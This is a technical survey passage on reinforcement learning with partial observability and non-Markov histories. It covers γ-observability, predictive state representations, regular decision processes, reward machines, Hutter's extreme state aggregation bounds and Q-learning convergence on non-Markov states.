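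OMLE needs few episodes but a huge amount of computation. A naive implementation would take on the order of e^(HS²A + HSO) computational steps, where S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations and H is the length of the episode. With two states, two actions, two observations and H = 20, that is e²⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, ignoring any constant in the exponent.

### When the distant past stops mattering

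Informative observations also make planning easier. Golowich and colleagues used nearly the same condition, called *γ-observability*, but measured the distance between beliefs differently. The switch sensor from the beginning has γ = 1/2. Even for sensors this simple, they knew of no earlier planning algorithm with both a guarantee and a running time below exponential.

Their main step was to show that the agent can recover from a wrong belief. Suppose two observers see the same actions and observations, but one starts with the correct belief and the other with no idea, giving each of the S states the same probability. After t steps, the expected distance between their beliefs (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most

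(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S

With γ = 1/2 and two states, this falls below 0.01 after 83 steps. A planner can therefore ignore everything that happened more than 83 steps ago and still have nearly the right belief about the hidden state. This holds however the hidden state changes, which is useful because designers can often improve a robot's sensors but can't change the physics of its surroundings.

The necessary window grows only with the logarithm of the problem size and the desired precision, so planning takes *quasipolynomial* time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also proved, again under a standard conjecture, that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time in general. The guarantee is still far from a practical method, because even with two actions and two observations there are about 10⁵⁰ different windows of 83 steps.

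An agent in a γ-observable world can forget the distant past because new observations keep giving it information about the hidden state. The corridor task, where a light at the start indicates the correct door, is not γ-observable because nothing the agent sees later repeats that information. The task is nevertheless easy to learn.

### States made of predictions

A learner can also describe its situation entirely by predictions about what it will observe, without using hidden states. Littman and Sutton proposed this approach, called a *predictive state representation* (PSR), in 2001. The state is a list of probabilities, each giving the chance of seeing particular observations if the learner takes particular actions. The list must be long enough to determine all other such probabilities.

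In the switch example, one number is enough. Let p be the probability that the next reading is 1. It starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it as follows:

- After a reading of 1, the new p is (p − 0.1875)/p.
- After a reading of 2, the new p is 0.1875/(1 − p).

After one reading of 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and after a second it rises to 0.7, the same values the belief would give. The constant 0.1875 is the probability that the first reading is 2 and the second is 1. The agent can estimate it by counting how often this happens over many episodes, without representing a switch.

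PSRs can represent every POMDP, including the combination lock, so efficient learning requires some further condition. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) notes that the existing guarantees for PSRs depend on parameters specific to PSRs, which don't translate directly to other classes. The closely related weakly revealing condition ensures that the agent can, in principle, work backwards from predictions to beliefs. Liu and colleagues used a representation similar to a PSR in their proof.

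Several earlier methods also required that actions preserve information about the hidden state. An action that resets a machine to its starting position violates this requirement, since the agent can no longer learn the previous position. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) continues research on relaxing such requirements.

### Histories that determine the state

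In the corridor problem, an agent that has seen the light and knows the rules can tell which door is right without using probabilities. Brafman and De Giacomo introduced a class of such environments in 2019, called *regular decision processes*. In these environments, a finite automaton reads the history and moves to a definite next state after each action and observation. The automaton's state and the next action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

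If the corridor has the same chance of ending at every step, five states are enough:

- **Start.** If the light shows left, go to *corridor, left*. If it shows right, go to *corridor, right*.
- **Corridor, left.** Stay here while the corridor continues. When the doors come into view, go to *doors, left*.
- **Corridor, right.** Do the same, but go to *doors, right*.
- **Doors, left.** The left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0.
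- **Doors, right.** The right door gives a reward of 1 and the left door gives 0.

The automaton keeps a record of the light for as long as necessary. Once the agent has the automaton, it can treat the automaton's states as those of an ordinary MDP.

Deb and colleagues describe regular decision processes as the POMDPs in which the agent can have "sharp beliefs", meaning that the history determines the hidden state exactly. They add that none of the well-known learnable classes of POMDPs, including the weakly revealing ones, covers all of them. The reverse is also true, as the examples so far show:

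| Environment | Finitely many hidden states? | Does each observation reveal enough? | Is a finite automaton enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a noisy sensor | Yes | Yes | No, the number of beliefs is unlimited |
| Corridor with a light | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combination lock | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward when heads and tails are level | No | No | No |

The combination lock has a finite automaton behind its history, because the agent's actions determine whether the lock is in a good or bad state. The lock is still hard to learn, so a finite automaton does not by itself make an environment easy to learn.

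### Reward machines

When only the reward depends on the past, the agent can recover an MDP by pairing the environment's state with the state of a small automaton called a *reward machine*. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a treasure hunt on a grid. An agent that finds a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 for the four steps. If it goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it earns 10, 0 and 0. The machine's state records which steps the agent has completed, information that its position on the grid doesn't provide.

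If no designer supplies the machine, the agent has to infer it from rewards. Rens and colleagues used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton by questioning a teacher. The learner can ask what rewards a sequence of events would produce, or whether its current guess at the machine is correct. If the guess is wrong, the teacher provides a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the guess fails. The number of questions is polynomial in the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples.

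In one method, the agent answers questions about particular sequences by carrying out those sequences. To do this, it must know how its actions affect the environment and be able to return to the start at any time. Nobody can tell it whether its guess about the hidden structure is correct, so it acts on the guess until a reward contradicts it. If it earns less than a domain expert has said is possible, it acts at random until it finds a contradiction.

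The lack of a teacher makes learning much harder. Suppose the agent faces the combination lock and guesses that no sequence produces a reward. A teacher would have to correct this guess by giving a sequence that does, which is the code. Without a teacher, the agent may have to try up to a million codes.

The machine also needs events as input, such as "the agent has found the map", but a camera supplies only images. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues had agents learn to recognise the events. In one of their tasks, the agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. It receives the task as a logical formula but isn't told which images correspond to "egg" or "lava". It learned this from images and occasional rewards while training on many tasks at once, and did almost as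 well as an agent that was told. It also handled new tasks made from the same events. But the formula already contains the structure of the machine, so the agent only had to learn what the symbols referred to. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is about inferring the machines themselves, including one for transitions that depend on the past.

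### Learning the automaton from experience

To learn a regular decision process without a teacher, an agent can compare what happens after different histories. Ronca and colleagues combined this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm builds the automaton outward from the start:

1. For every state it has confirmed, it adds a candidate for each action, observation and reward that could come next.
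2. It collects episodes that pass through a candidate and records how they continue.
3. If the continuations differ statistically from those of every confirmed state, it confirms the candidate as a new state. If they match those of an existing state, it merges the two.
4. Meanwhile, a standard MDP algorithm acts within the confirmed part. It either finds a near-optimal policy there or reaches the candidates often enough to settle them.

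This method provably finds a near-optimal policy with high probability. The number of episodes depends on the size of the automaton, the requirements of the MDP algorithm and how easily the statistical test can tell states apart. The last factor, *distinguishability*, is the smallest difference between the continuations of any two states that should be separate.

In the experiments, the algorithm's performance depended mostly on distinguishability. The algorithm coped with a corridor of 64 columns guarded by enemies, whose positions depended on what had happened before. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent's position was invisible 20% of the time, it reached optimal behaviour after about 500,000 episodes, which is a lot for such a small world. It did badly on several problems with low distinguishability. One had the same structure as a combination lock: a row of slot machines where a secret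 sequence of pulls guarantees the maximum reward from then on.

The lock has extremely low distinguishability because its good and bad states differ only in whether the lock can still be opened. After the first step of a 20-step code, an agent that acts at random opens the lock from the good state with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 500,000, and never opens it from the bad state.

An agent may also have to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, introduced an algorithm with a guarantee for this case, called RegORL. It compares states by the probabilities of exact continuations. Deb and colleagues found that this can make an easy problem look hard. In their version of the corridor, the agent sees one of two meaningless patterns at random at each step. Any exact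 continuation through N steps of corridor then has a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ at most, so the measured difference between "left" and "right" is equally small. (They also found an error in the earlier proof, and correcting it made the dependence on distinguishability worse.)

Their solution was to compare the probabilities of broader events, such as "a reward follows the action *north* at some point". If the recorded agent chose north or south at random when it reached the end, this event has probability 0.5 in one state and 0 in the other, whatever the length of the corridor. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes their algorithm needs is

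C · log|X| / (d · μ²)

Here μ is the distinguishability and |X| is the number of events the algorithm compares. C measures how much more often the optimal policy visits the important situations than the recorded agent did, and d is the probability of the rarest situation the optimal policy encounters. In a 20-step corridor, raising μ from 2⁻²⁰ to 0.5 reduces the factor 1/μ² from about a trillion to 4.

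In practice, the new method handled corridors of up to 100 steps, and its running time grew linearly. A version that compared exact continuations exceeded a 30-minute limit for 20 runs once episodes were longer than about 15 steps. But someone has to choose the events in advance. If none of them separates two states that need separating, μ is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. The broader events also don't help with the combination lock, because "the lock opens" still has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁹.

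### Data that can never settle the question

Distinguishability depends on how the recorded agent behaved as well as on the environment. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, studied the case in which distinguishability is exactly zero. They imagine a freight planner who stops using a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner can't learn from the records whether delays on that route tend to last into the next period, however many years the records cover, because they never use the route in the period after a late delivery.

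The formal example is a small maze with two actions, *wait* and *run*. The first observation is either "left" or "right". In one model, running reveals the same side again, while in the other it produces "left" or "right" at random. Waiting gives a random result in both models. If the recorded agent always waited, the two models assign the same probability to every record, so the data do not change the odds between them.

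Visiting every state doesn't prevent this. In the model with memory, the waiting agent is in the "left" state half the time and in the "right" state the other half, but the data lack a particular action in those states. For an ordinary MDP, data that cover every action in every state are enough, and the learner can check this coverage by counting. Here the learner can't see the automaton's states, so it can't make these counts.

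Murjani and Patel's algorithm checks for the problem by running the two candidate automata side by side. Starting from both initial states, it follows every action the recorded agent might take and every observation that might result. At each pair of states it reaches, it compares the two models' predictions for the agent's possible actions. If the predictions never differ, the models can't be distinguished using data from that agent, however much is collected. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the shortest sequence that leads to a difference. The running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of state pairs, actions and observations, and a check of about a million pairs took under five seconds.

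RegORL's guarantee requires positive distinguishability, but in three of the four test environments it was zero. In each case, adding the one action that the algorithm identified made it positive. A learner can therefore find out whether it needs more data or different behaviour, provided that it can already write down the two automata it wants to compare. Checking whether the data can single out one automaton among all those of a given kind is still an open problem.

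## What must a summary of the history preserve?

Beliefs and automata let an agent predict what it will observe next. An agent that only maximizes reward may not need to predict that much. It can treat two situations alike even if they will develop quite differently, as long as each action has the same value in both. Hutter worked out the limits of this idea in his paper on extreme state aggregation, which replaces the Markov property with a weaker condition on values.

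### Three demands on a feature map

The designer of a feature map can be more or less strict about which histories may share a state. The table lists the possible requirements from strictest to loosest.

| Demand | What all histories in one state must have in common |
|---|---|
| Markov | The probabilities of the next state and reward, for every action |
| Q-uniform | The optimal Q-value of every action |
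| Value-and-action-uniform | The optimal value and an optimal action |

Hutter proved that histories in the same Markov state have the same optimal Q-values, so every Markov map is Q-uniform. Every Q-uniform map is also value-and-action-uniform, because the optimal value is the highest Q-value.

A Q-uniform map need not be Markov. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there is only one action. After one history, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 at the next step and nothing afterward. After another, it gets nothing at the next step, a reward of 1 at the step after that, and nothing afterward. Both histories have a value of 0.9, so a Q-uniform map can merge them, but a Markov map can't because their next rewards differ.

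Suppose the same action is best after two histories and is worth 5 after each, while the only alternative is worth 4.9 after one and 0 after the other. A value-and-action-uniform map can merge these histories, but a Q-uniform map must keep them separate because the alternative's values differ.

### The surrogate MDP

When a state contains histories with different prospects, it has no single transition rule. Hutter constructs one by averaging. For each state s and action a, take any weights B(h | s, a) that add up to 1 over the histories h in s. The *surrogate MDP* then has the transition rule

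p(s′r′ | s, a) = Σ B(h | s, a) · μ(s′r′ | h, a)

Here μ(s′r′ | h, a) is the true probability that the next state is s′ and the next reward is r′, and the sum runs over the histories in s. The result is an ordinary finite MDP for any environment, so a computer can solve it efficiently. But its predictions may be poor, as they were for the ball rolling along a track.

An agent that estimates transition probabilities by counting automatically ends up with a surrogate MDP, because each history contributes to the counts according to how often the agent has been in it. Hutter proved that the resulting estimates converge to a surrogate MDP under fairly weak conditions, for example when the sequence of states, actions and rewards is ergodic and its probabilities don't change over time.

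The weights depend on how the agent explores. In the world where the correct action alternates between A and B, this dependence was enough to reverse the agent's conclusion about which action is better. So it is important to know when the surrogate's optimal policy works well in the real environment for every choice of weights.

### Why similar Q-values are enough

Suppose that for every action, the optimal Q-values of any two histories in the same state differ by at most ε. Hutter proved that an agent following the surrogate's optimal policy then loses at most

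2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy, starting from any history. The theorem holds for every environment and every choice of weights, whether or not the states are Markov.

For the proof, let Q(h, a) be the optimal Q-value in the real environment and q(s, a) the optimal Q-value in the surrogate. Let d be the largest gap between Q(h, a) and q(s, a) over all actions a and all histories h with state s.

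1. Average Q(h, a) over the histories in s, using the weights B. Expand each term into the next reward plus γ times the value of the next history.
2. Replace the value of the next history with the surrogate value of its state. This changes the result by at most γd.
3. The weights now combine the true probabilities exactly as in the definition of p, so the result is q(s, a). This means that q(s, a) is within γd of the average.
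4. Each Q(h, a) is within ε of the average, because the Q-values in one state differ by at most ε. Therefore d ≤ γd + ε, which gives d ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
5. The action with the highest q(s, a) may not be the best one after h, but it is at most 2d worse, since the surrogate misjudges each action by at most d. Losing up to 2d at every step costs at most 2d/(1 − γ) in total, which is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

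Hutter's proof for Markov states needed the Markov property to replace the probabilities given the history with those given the state. Here the averaging allows this replacement instead, but introduces the extra ε. If ε is 0, the surrogate's optimal policy is also optimal in the real environment.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, and the Q-values within a state must agree to within 0.005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. In the world with alternating correct actions, the Q-values in the two hidden states differ by 2. The theorem's bound on the loss is then 400, which is uninformative because no policy there can lose more than 20.

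### An example with two non-Markov states

Hutter illustrates the theorem with a four-observation process in which actions have no effect. The rewards below follow Majeed and Hutter's paper on Q-learning, which uses the same process. The agent gets each reward as it leaves its observation.

| Observation | Reward | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.24 | 01 or 10, equally likely |
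| 01 | (1 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.76 | 00 or 11, equally likely |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 01 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 00 |

If the agent keeps only the last digit, state 0 contains 00 and 10, and state 1 contains 01 and 11. These states are not Markov, because the next state is 0 half the time after 00 but never after 10. Someone who saw only the states could notice this, because a 0 right after a 1 is followed by another 0 half the time, but two 0s in a row are always followed by a 1.

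The values within each state are nevertheless identical:

V(00) = V(10) = γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9

V(01) = V(11) = 1/(1 − γ²), which is 5.26 at γ = 0.9

After 10, the agent gets no immediate reward but is sure to reach 01 next, so its future is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. After 00, it has an even chance of reaching the better state, so its future is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the immediate reward of 0.24 brings the total to the same 4.74.

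In the long run, the process visits 00 twice as often as 10. An agent that learns by counting will therefore estimate that state 0 has an average reward of 0.16 and is followed by another 0 a third of the time. With equal weights on 00 and 10, these estimates would be 0.12 and a quarter. The weights for state 1 can vary in the same way. Each choice of weights gives a different surrogate MDP, but they all have the values 4.74 and 5.26. Majeed and Hutter showed that Q-learning also finds these values.

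The older theory of state aggregation relied on *bisimulation*, which merges states only if their rewards and transitions at least approximately match. By that standard, 00 and 10 are much too different to merge.

However, the values are equal only because Hutter chose the rewards to suit the discount factor. If γ changes to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, the value of 00 is 0.72 and the value of 10 is 0.64. Exact Q-uniformity without the Markov property is probably rare outside constructed examples, so the version of the theorem with a positive ε matters more in practice.

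### When the best action is the only thing preserved

An agent needs its state to tell it what to do, so one might think that it can merge any histories that have the same optimal action. Hutter gives a counterexample with two situations and two actions, α and β:

| Action | Reward in situation 0 | Reward in situation 1 | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

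If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and α is better in both situations. Suppose we merge the two situations into one state, and the agent judges each action by taking only that action for a long run. While it takes α, it is always in situation 0 and earns 1/6. While it takes β, it spends half its time in each situation and earns 1/4 on average. β is therefore the better action in the merged model.

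The model gives β credit for leading to situation 1, which should not matter to an agent with γ = 0. The result depends on the weights. If the agent chose between α and β by tossing a fair coin at every step, it would try both actions in the same mix of situations. Its averages would be 0.375 for α and 0.125 for β, and it would correctly choose α. With a Q-uniform map, the way the agent explored would not matter. Hutter notes that the reversal in this example occurs for every γ below 2/5, and that other examples produce a reversal for larger discount factors.

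The two situations merged into this state have different optimal values, 1/6 and 1. Hutter proved that this kind of reversal can't happen if all histories in each state have exactly the same optimal value and the same optimal action. An inferior action is then worth less than the shared optimal value in every history, so it is also worth less on average, however the histories are weighted.

### One bound for every environment

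If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Q-value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Someone who knew the optimal Q-values could therefore construct an approximately Q-uniform map for any environment:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) into bins of width ε.
2. For each history, write down which bin each action's optimal Q-value falls into.
3. Put two histories in the same state if their lists are identical.

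With |A| actions, there are about (1/(ε(1 − γ)))^|A| possible lists. To limit the agent's loss to ε′, the theorem requires ε = ε′(1 − γ)²/2. Substituting this and rounding up gives Hutter's bound:

number of states ≤ ( 3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³) )^|A|

For γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the bins are 0.005 wide. Each action has about 2,000 of them, rounded up to 3,000 in the formula. The bound is 9 million states for two actions and about 6 × 10³⁴ for ten.

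The bound doesn't depend on the number of observations or on how the environment uses the past. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) contrast this with Markov states. If a Markov map builds its states from camera images, a sharper camera requires more states, even if the extra detail doesn't affect the reward. Majeed and Hutter knew of no other method with a bound that holds for all environments.

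The bound even covers environments that no finite POMDP can represent, such as the one that gives a reward of 1 whenever heads and tails have come up equally often. If one side is ahead by 74 or more, the next reward is at least 74 steps away, so with γ = 0.9 the total discounted future reward is less than 0.005. A map can put all histories with a lead of 74 or more in one state and use 74 other states for leads of 0 to 73, and these 75 states preserve the values to within 0.005.

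But an agent can need a lot of memory even when there are few states. The state is the same for every lead of 74 or more, yet the agent must keep counting, with no upper limit, to notice when the lead falls back to 73. Hutter's theorem limits how many states the agent has to learn about, but not how hard it is to work out which state it is in.

### Choosing actions one binary digit at a time

Hutter's bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. Majeed and Hutter (2020) reduced this effect by having the agent spell out each action in binary, one digit at a time. Sixteen actions, for example, can have the codes 0000 to 1111. After each of the first three digits, the agent gets a reward of 0 and sees the last observation again. The environment responds only when the code is complete. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, some actions get more than one code.

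The agent now has only two actions, but each original action takes d steps, one for each digit of its code. To keep the agent's preferences the same, the discount factor per digit must be γ^(1/d). With γ = 0.9 and four digits, this is about 0.974. The value of a partial code is that of the best action still available, discounted for the digits left to choose. Majeed and Hutter proved that a near-optimal policy for choosing digits is also near-optimal in the original environment.

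Hutter's bound for two actions, with the new discount factor, leads to

number of states ≤ 4 · ⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / ( γ² · ε′² · (1 − γ)⁶ )

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The number of states now grows with a power of the logarithm of |A| and no longer exponentially. With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁰ for sixteen actions, which also covers the case of ten. For 1,024 actions it is about 9 × 10¹².

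These numbers are still far too large for a table of values, and Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that the bound is huge for any reasonable choice of γ and ε′. Their bound grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), though they point out that the best achievable bound grows with the cube even when the states are Markov. They left open whether a more direct way of grouping histories could do as well without the binary codes.

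### Can the map preserve even less?

A value-and-action-uniform map would need far fewer states, because it records one value and one action per history instead of a value for every action. The number of states would grow only in proportion to |A|. Hutter had shown that such a map works if the optimal values within each state are exactly equal. Whether the agent's loss is still small if they differ by up to ε was Open Problem 10 in his 2014 list.

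The loss can be arbitrarily large even if the optimal action is the same throughout each state and the optimal values differ by at most ε. The journal version of the paper, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016), shows this with a counterexample, which Majeed restates in his 2021 thesis. For any discount factor and any number C, there is an environment, a map and a set of weights that meet both conditions but give a loss of at least C.

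Hutter's counterexample uses arbitrarily large rewards, but the problem also arises when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, let γ = 0 and consider two situations with these rewards:

| Action | Reward in situation 1 | Reward in situation 2 | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.50 | 0.48 | Always 2 |
| β | 0.49 | 0 | 1 with probability 99%, otherwise 2 |

Again α is always better, but the optimal values differ by only 0.02. If the agent tries each action many times in a row, it averages 0.48 with α and about 0.485 with β, so it settles on β and loses 0.48 whenever it is in situation 2. Bringing the optimal values closer together doesn't solve the problem, because situation 2 could also be rarer under β.

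The agent in this example is rarely in situation 2, so its average loss is only about 0.015 per step. Majeed used sets of 1,000 random MDPs with 64 states and two actions to test whether the average loss is always small. He found no linear relationship between how rare a situation was and how much the agent lost in it. When the values of merged situations differed by up to 2, the average loss was above 10 in most of the MDPs.

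Majeed concluded that a bound on the average loss is unlikely, but the evidence for this is weak. With γ = 0.9, a bound of 2/(1 − γ)² would allow an average loss of 200. He also reports that he saw no bound when the merged values were exactly equal. Hutter's theorem guarantees no loss in that case if the optimal action is also the same, so those tests probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

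Majeed also proposed a stricter rule, under which two histories can share a state only if they have similar optimal values, the same optimal action and the same set of near-optimal actions. This would separate the two situations above, because β is nearly as good as α in situation 1 but much worse in situation 2. He conjectured that the surrogate's optimal policy is then always near-optimal. His random tests produced no counterexample, but he had no proof.

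The conjecture follows from bounds that Hutter had already proved if "near-optimal" is defined loosely enough. When the optimal values in each state differ by at most ε, it is enough to count an action as near-optimal if its value is within 4ε/(1 − γ)² of the best.

1. Hutter showed that the action chosen by the surrogate's policy has an average Q-value, over the histories in the state, at most 3ε/(1 − γ)² below the optimal value of any of them.
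2. If the action were not near-optimal after any of these histories, its average would be lower than that. So it is near-optimal after at least one of them.
3. All histories in the state have the same near-optimal actions, so it is near-optimal after all of them.
4. The agent therefore loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ)² per step, or 4ε/(1 − γ)³ in total.

For ten actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1, such a map needs about 200 million states. That is far fewer than 6 × 10³⁴, but the number of states roughly doubles with each additional action, so binary codes are better when there are many actions.

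### The map depends on values the agent doesn't know

The main objection to extreme aggregation is that it seems circular. Constructing the map requires knowing the optimal Q-value of every action after every history, but anyone who knew those values could take the best action each time without states. Hutter raises this objection himself and asks whether his bound is more than a theoretical curiosity.

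Hutter argues that the agent can search a large collection of candidate maps for a good one instead of constructing the map from Q-values. If at least one candidate is approximately Q-uniform, and the search tends to favour such maps, the agent can treat the resulting states as Markov without checking whether they are. He adds that his results may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well in other environments.

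One can also know that two Q-values are equal without knowing what they are. In a symmetrical maze, for instance, going left in one half is worth as much as going right in the other. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) extended the guarantees to maps that merge history-action pairs, which can exploit such symmetries even if the resulting states are not Markov.

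Hutter's reply makes it more plausible that the candidates include a good map, since more maps count as good. It doesn't explain how to recognise one, and he concedes that the agent can't verify Q-uniformity in practice. The surrogate's Bellman equations always have a solution, even if the map puts every history in the same state, so a bad map can produce consistent values. The Markov property is easier to test, because the agent can check whether older observations improve its predictions. But the two-state map in Hutter's example would fail this test, even though it preserves the values exactly. In 2014, Hutter wrote that nobody had developed an algorithm that learns non-Markov maps with a performance guarantee, and in 2021 Majeed still described finding a sound one as a high priority.

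## When does Q-learning work on non-Markov experience?

An agent that has a feature map φ, from a designer or from a search, can run ordinary Q-learning on the states s = φ(h). After each step, it moves q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward the target r′ + γ · max q(s′, a′).

If the map is Q-uniform, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values even when the states aren't Markov. Without Q-uniformity, they usually still converge, but to other values, which may not be useful.

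### One fixed point for every history

Majeed and Hutter proved the first of these results by following the standard proof for MDPs and letting the contraction depend on the history. For a history h in state s, define

F_h q(s, a) = Σ p_h(s′r′ | s, a) · [ r′ + γ · max q(s′, a′) ]

where p_h is the true probability of the next state and reward after h. This is the average target of the update, given everything that has happened so far.

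1. The actual target is F_h q plus noise. The noise averages to zero given the history, and its variance is bounded because the rewards are.
2. Each F_h is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, the results of applying F_h to them differ by at most γd, because the rewards and probabilities are the same in both.
3. Let q*(s, a) be the optimal Q-value that all histories in s share. Putting q* into F_h gives the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for h, which equals q*(s, a) again. So q* is a fixed point of F_h for every history h.
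4. Every update therefore pulls the estimates toward q*, and the largest error in the average target is at most γ times the largest error in the estimates. An earlier theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis covers sequences of contractions that change at every step but share a fixed point. By that theorem, the estimates converge to q* with probability 1.

Q-uniformity enters only at step 3. The proof allows the transition probabilities to change forever, as long as the optimal Q-values stay the same.

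### A lock that remembers how often it opened

Majeed and Hutter tested this on a process that no finite POMDP can represent. The agent repeatedly enters one of two keys, x or y. The environment always rejects the wrong key and accepts the right one with probability p, which is the share of entered keys it has accepted so far or 0.01, whichever is larger.

The agent's state is the number of rejections since the environment last accepted a key, or since the start if it has not yet accepted one, capped at 2. The right key is x in states 0 and 1, and y in state 2. A wrong key earns −3. The reward for a right key depends on p, as the table shows for γ = 0.9.

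| State | Reward for the right key | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | Optimal Q-value, right key | Optimal Q-value, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 − 1.8p | 2.08 | 1.2 | 3 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 1 − 2.7p | 0.97 | −0.35 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2.7p | −0.03 | −1.35 | 0 | −3 |

(The paper prints −2 for the wrong key in state 0, but its own rewards give −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1.)

When p is higher, the agent is more likely to return to the valuable state 0, but the lower reward exactly cancels this advantage. In state 2, for example, the right key is worth −2.7p + 0.9 × 3p = 0 for every p. If the agent estimates the value of state 0 as 2 instead of 3, the average target for the right key in state 2 is −0.09 when p = 0.1 and −0.81 when p = 0.9. Both targets are within 0.9 of the correct value of 0, as the contraction requires for an error of 1.

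Starting with all estimates at 0, Q-learning learned the optimal Q-values, on average over 50 runs. This agrees with the theorem, but the test was probably less demanding than it looks, because p probably stayed close to its minimum in most runs. Even an agent that always enters the right key has only about an even chance of an acceptance in its first 69 attempts, and one acceptance in 69 is a share of 1.4%. The rewards also had to be chosen to suit γ, as in Hutter's four-observation example.

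### How strong is the assumption that states recur?

Besides Q-uniformity, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes for each state-action pair add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n on the n-th visit qualifies, while a constant step size doesn't.
- The sequence of states is ergodic, which Majeed and Hutter define as every state being reachable from every other under any policy.

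The designer controls the step sizes, and bounded rewards are a mild requirement, but ergodicity is a much stronger one. Taken literally, it rules out even the lock, because an agent that always enters x never leaves state 2 once it gets there. The proof requires only the weaker condition, also stated by Majeed and Hutter, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This is why the lock has a minimum acceptance probability, without which the share of accepted keys would start at zero and stay there.

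The requirement applies to states, not histories, so it can hold even if no history repeats. But it rules out traps. Suppose a robot gets no reward after it drives off a cliff, while every history before that has a positive value. A Q-uniform map can't map the two kinds of history to the same state, so the robot never sees its earlier states again and stops learning about them.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) describes a practical case in which a detector watches a stream of data and has to raise an alarm soon after the data change. The detector summarises the evidence in a running score, which drifts upward after the change and eventually stops returning to low values, so the process isn't ergodic. The paper restores ergodicity by restarting the process whenever it reaches a chosen set of situations. It justifies the restarts by assuming that the training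 data come from a simulation, but an agent with a single life can't restart.

### Convergence without Q-uniformity

Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning converges without Q-uniformity, as long as long-run averages converge and state-action pairs keep recurring. It converges to the optimal Q-values of the averaged MDP, in which each pair's reward and transition probabilities are its long-run average reward and next-state frequencies.

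The proof splits the difference between each target and the limit into two parts. The first is the deviation of the sampled reward and next state from their long-run averages, with the next state's value fixed at its limit. Since those values are fixed and the step size is 1/n, the accumulated effect of this part is a plain average over visits, which goes to zero by assumption. The second part comes from errors in the current estimate of the next state's value and is at most γ times the largest error. The deviations therefore have to average to zero only in the long run, not in expectation given the past.

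Kara and Yüksel illustrate the result with a machine that breaks down. A hidden disturbance is present at each step with probability 60% if it was present at the previous step, and 10% if it was not. A disturbance breaks the machine, or keeps it broken, whatever the agent does. Without one, a working machine keeps working and any repair succeeds. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step, a repair costs 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. The agent sees only whether the machine works, and it explores by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to repair it.

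In the averaged MDP, a repair works 53% of the time, and the agent learns to repair the machine whenever it is broken. The total discounted cost is about 1.66. But immediately after a breakdown, the disturbance is still present 60% of the time, so a repair has only a 40% chance of working. If the agent waits one step, the chance rises to 60%. An agent that also remembers whether the machine worked one step earlier learns to wait, and its cost falls to about 1.59, even though its states still aren't Markov.

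### What is Q-uniformity necessary for?

Majeed and Hutter call Q-uniformity a necessary and sufficient condition for Q-learning to converge. They argue that it is necessary because, without it, a single number q(s, a) can't equal the different optimal Q-values of the histories in s. This makes Q-uniformity necessary for reaching the optimal Q-values, but the estimates can converge without it, as they do in the machine example, where a broken machine's prospects depend on how recently it broke.

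An agent can behave well even with wrong value estimates, as long as they rank the best action first. Convergence guarantees very little about behaviour. In the two-state world where the correct action alternates, the estimates converged but still led the agent to the wrong action at almost every step.

Neither theorem implies the other. Suppose the lock accepted right keys with probability 0.1 for the first 10 steps, 0.9 for the next 100, 0.1 for the next 1,000, and so on, with rewards adjusted as before. The long-run averages would never converge, so Kara and Yüksel's theorem wouldn't apply. The optimal Q-values would still be constant within each state, so an agent that kept trying every action in every state would learn them.

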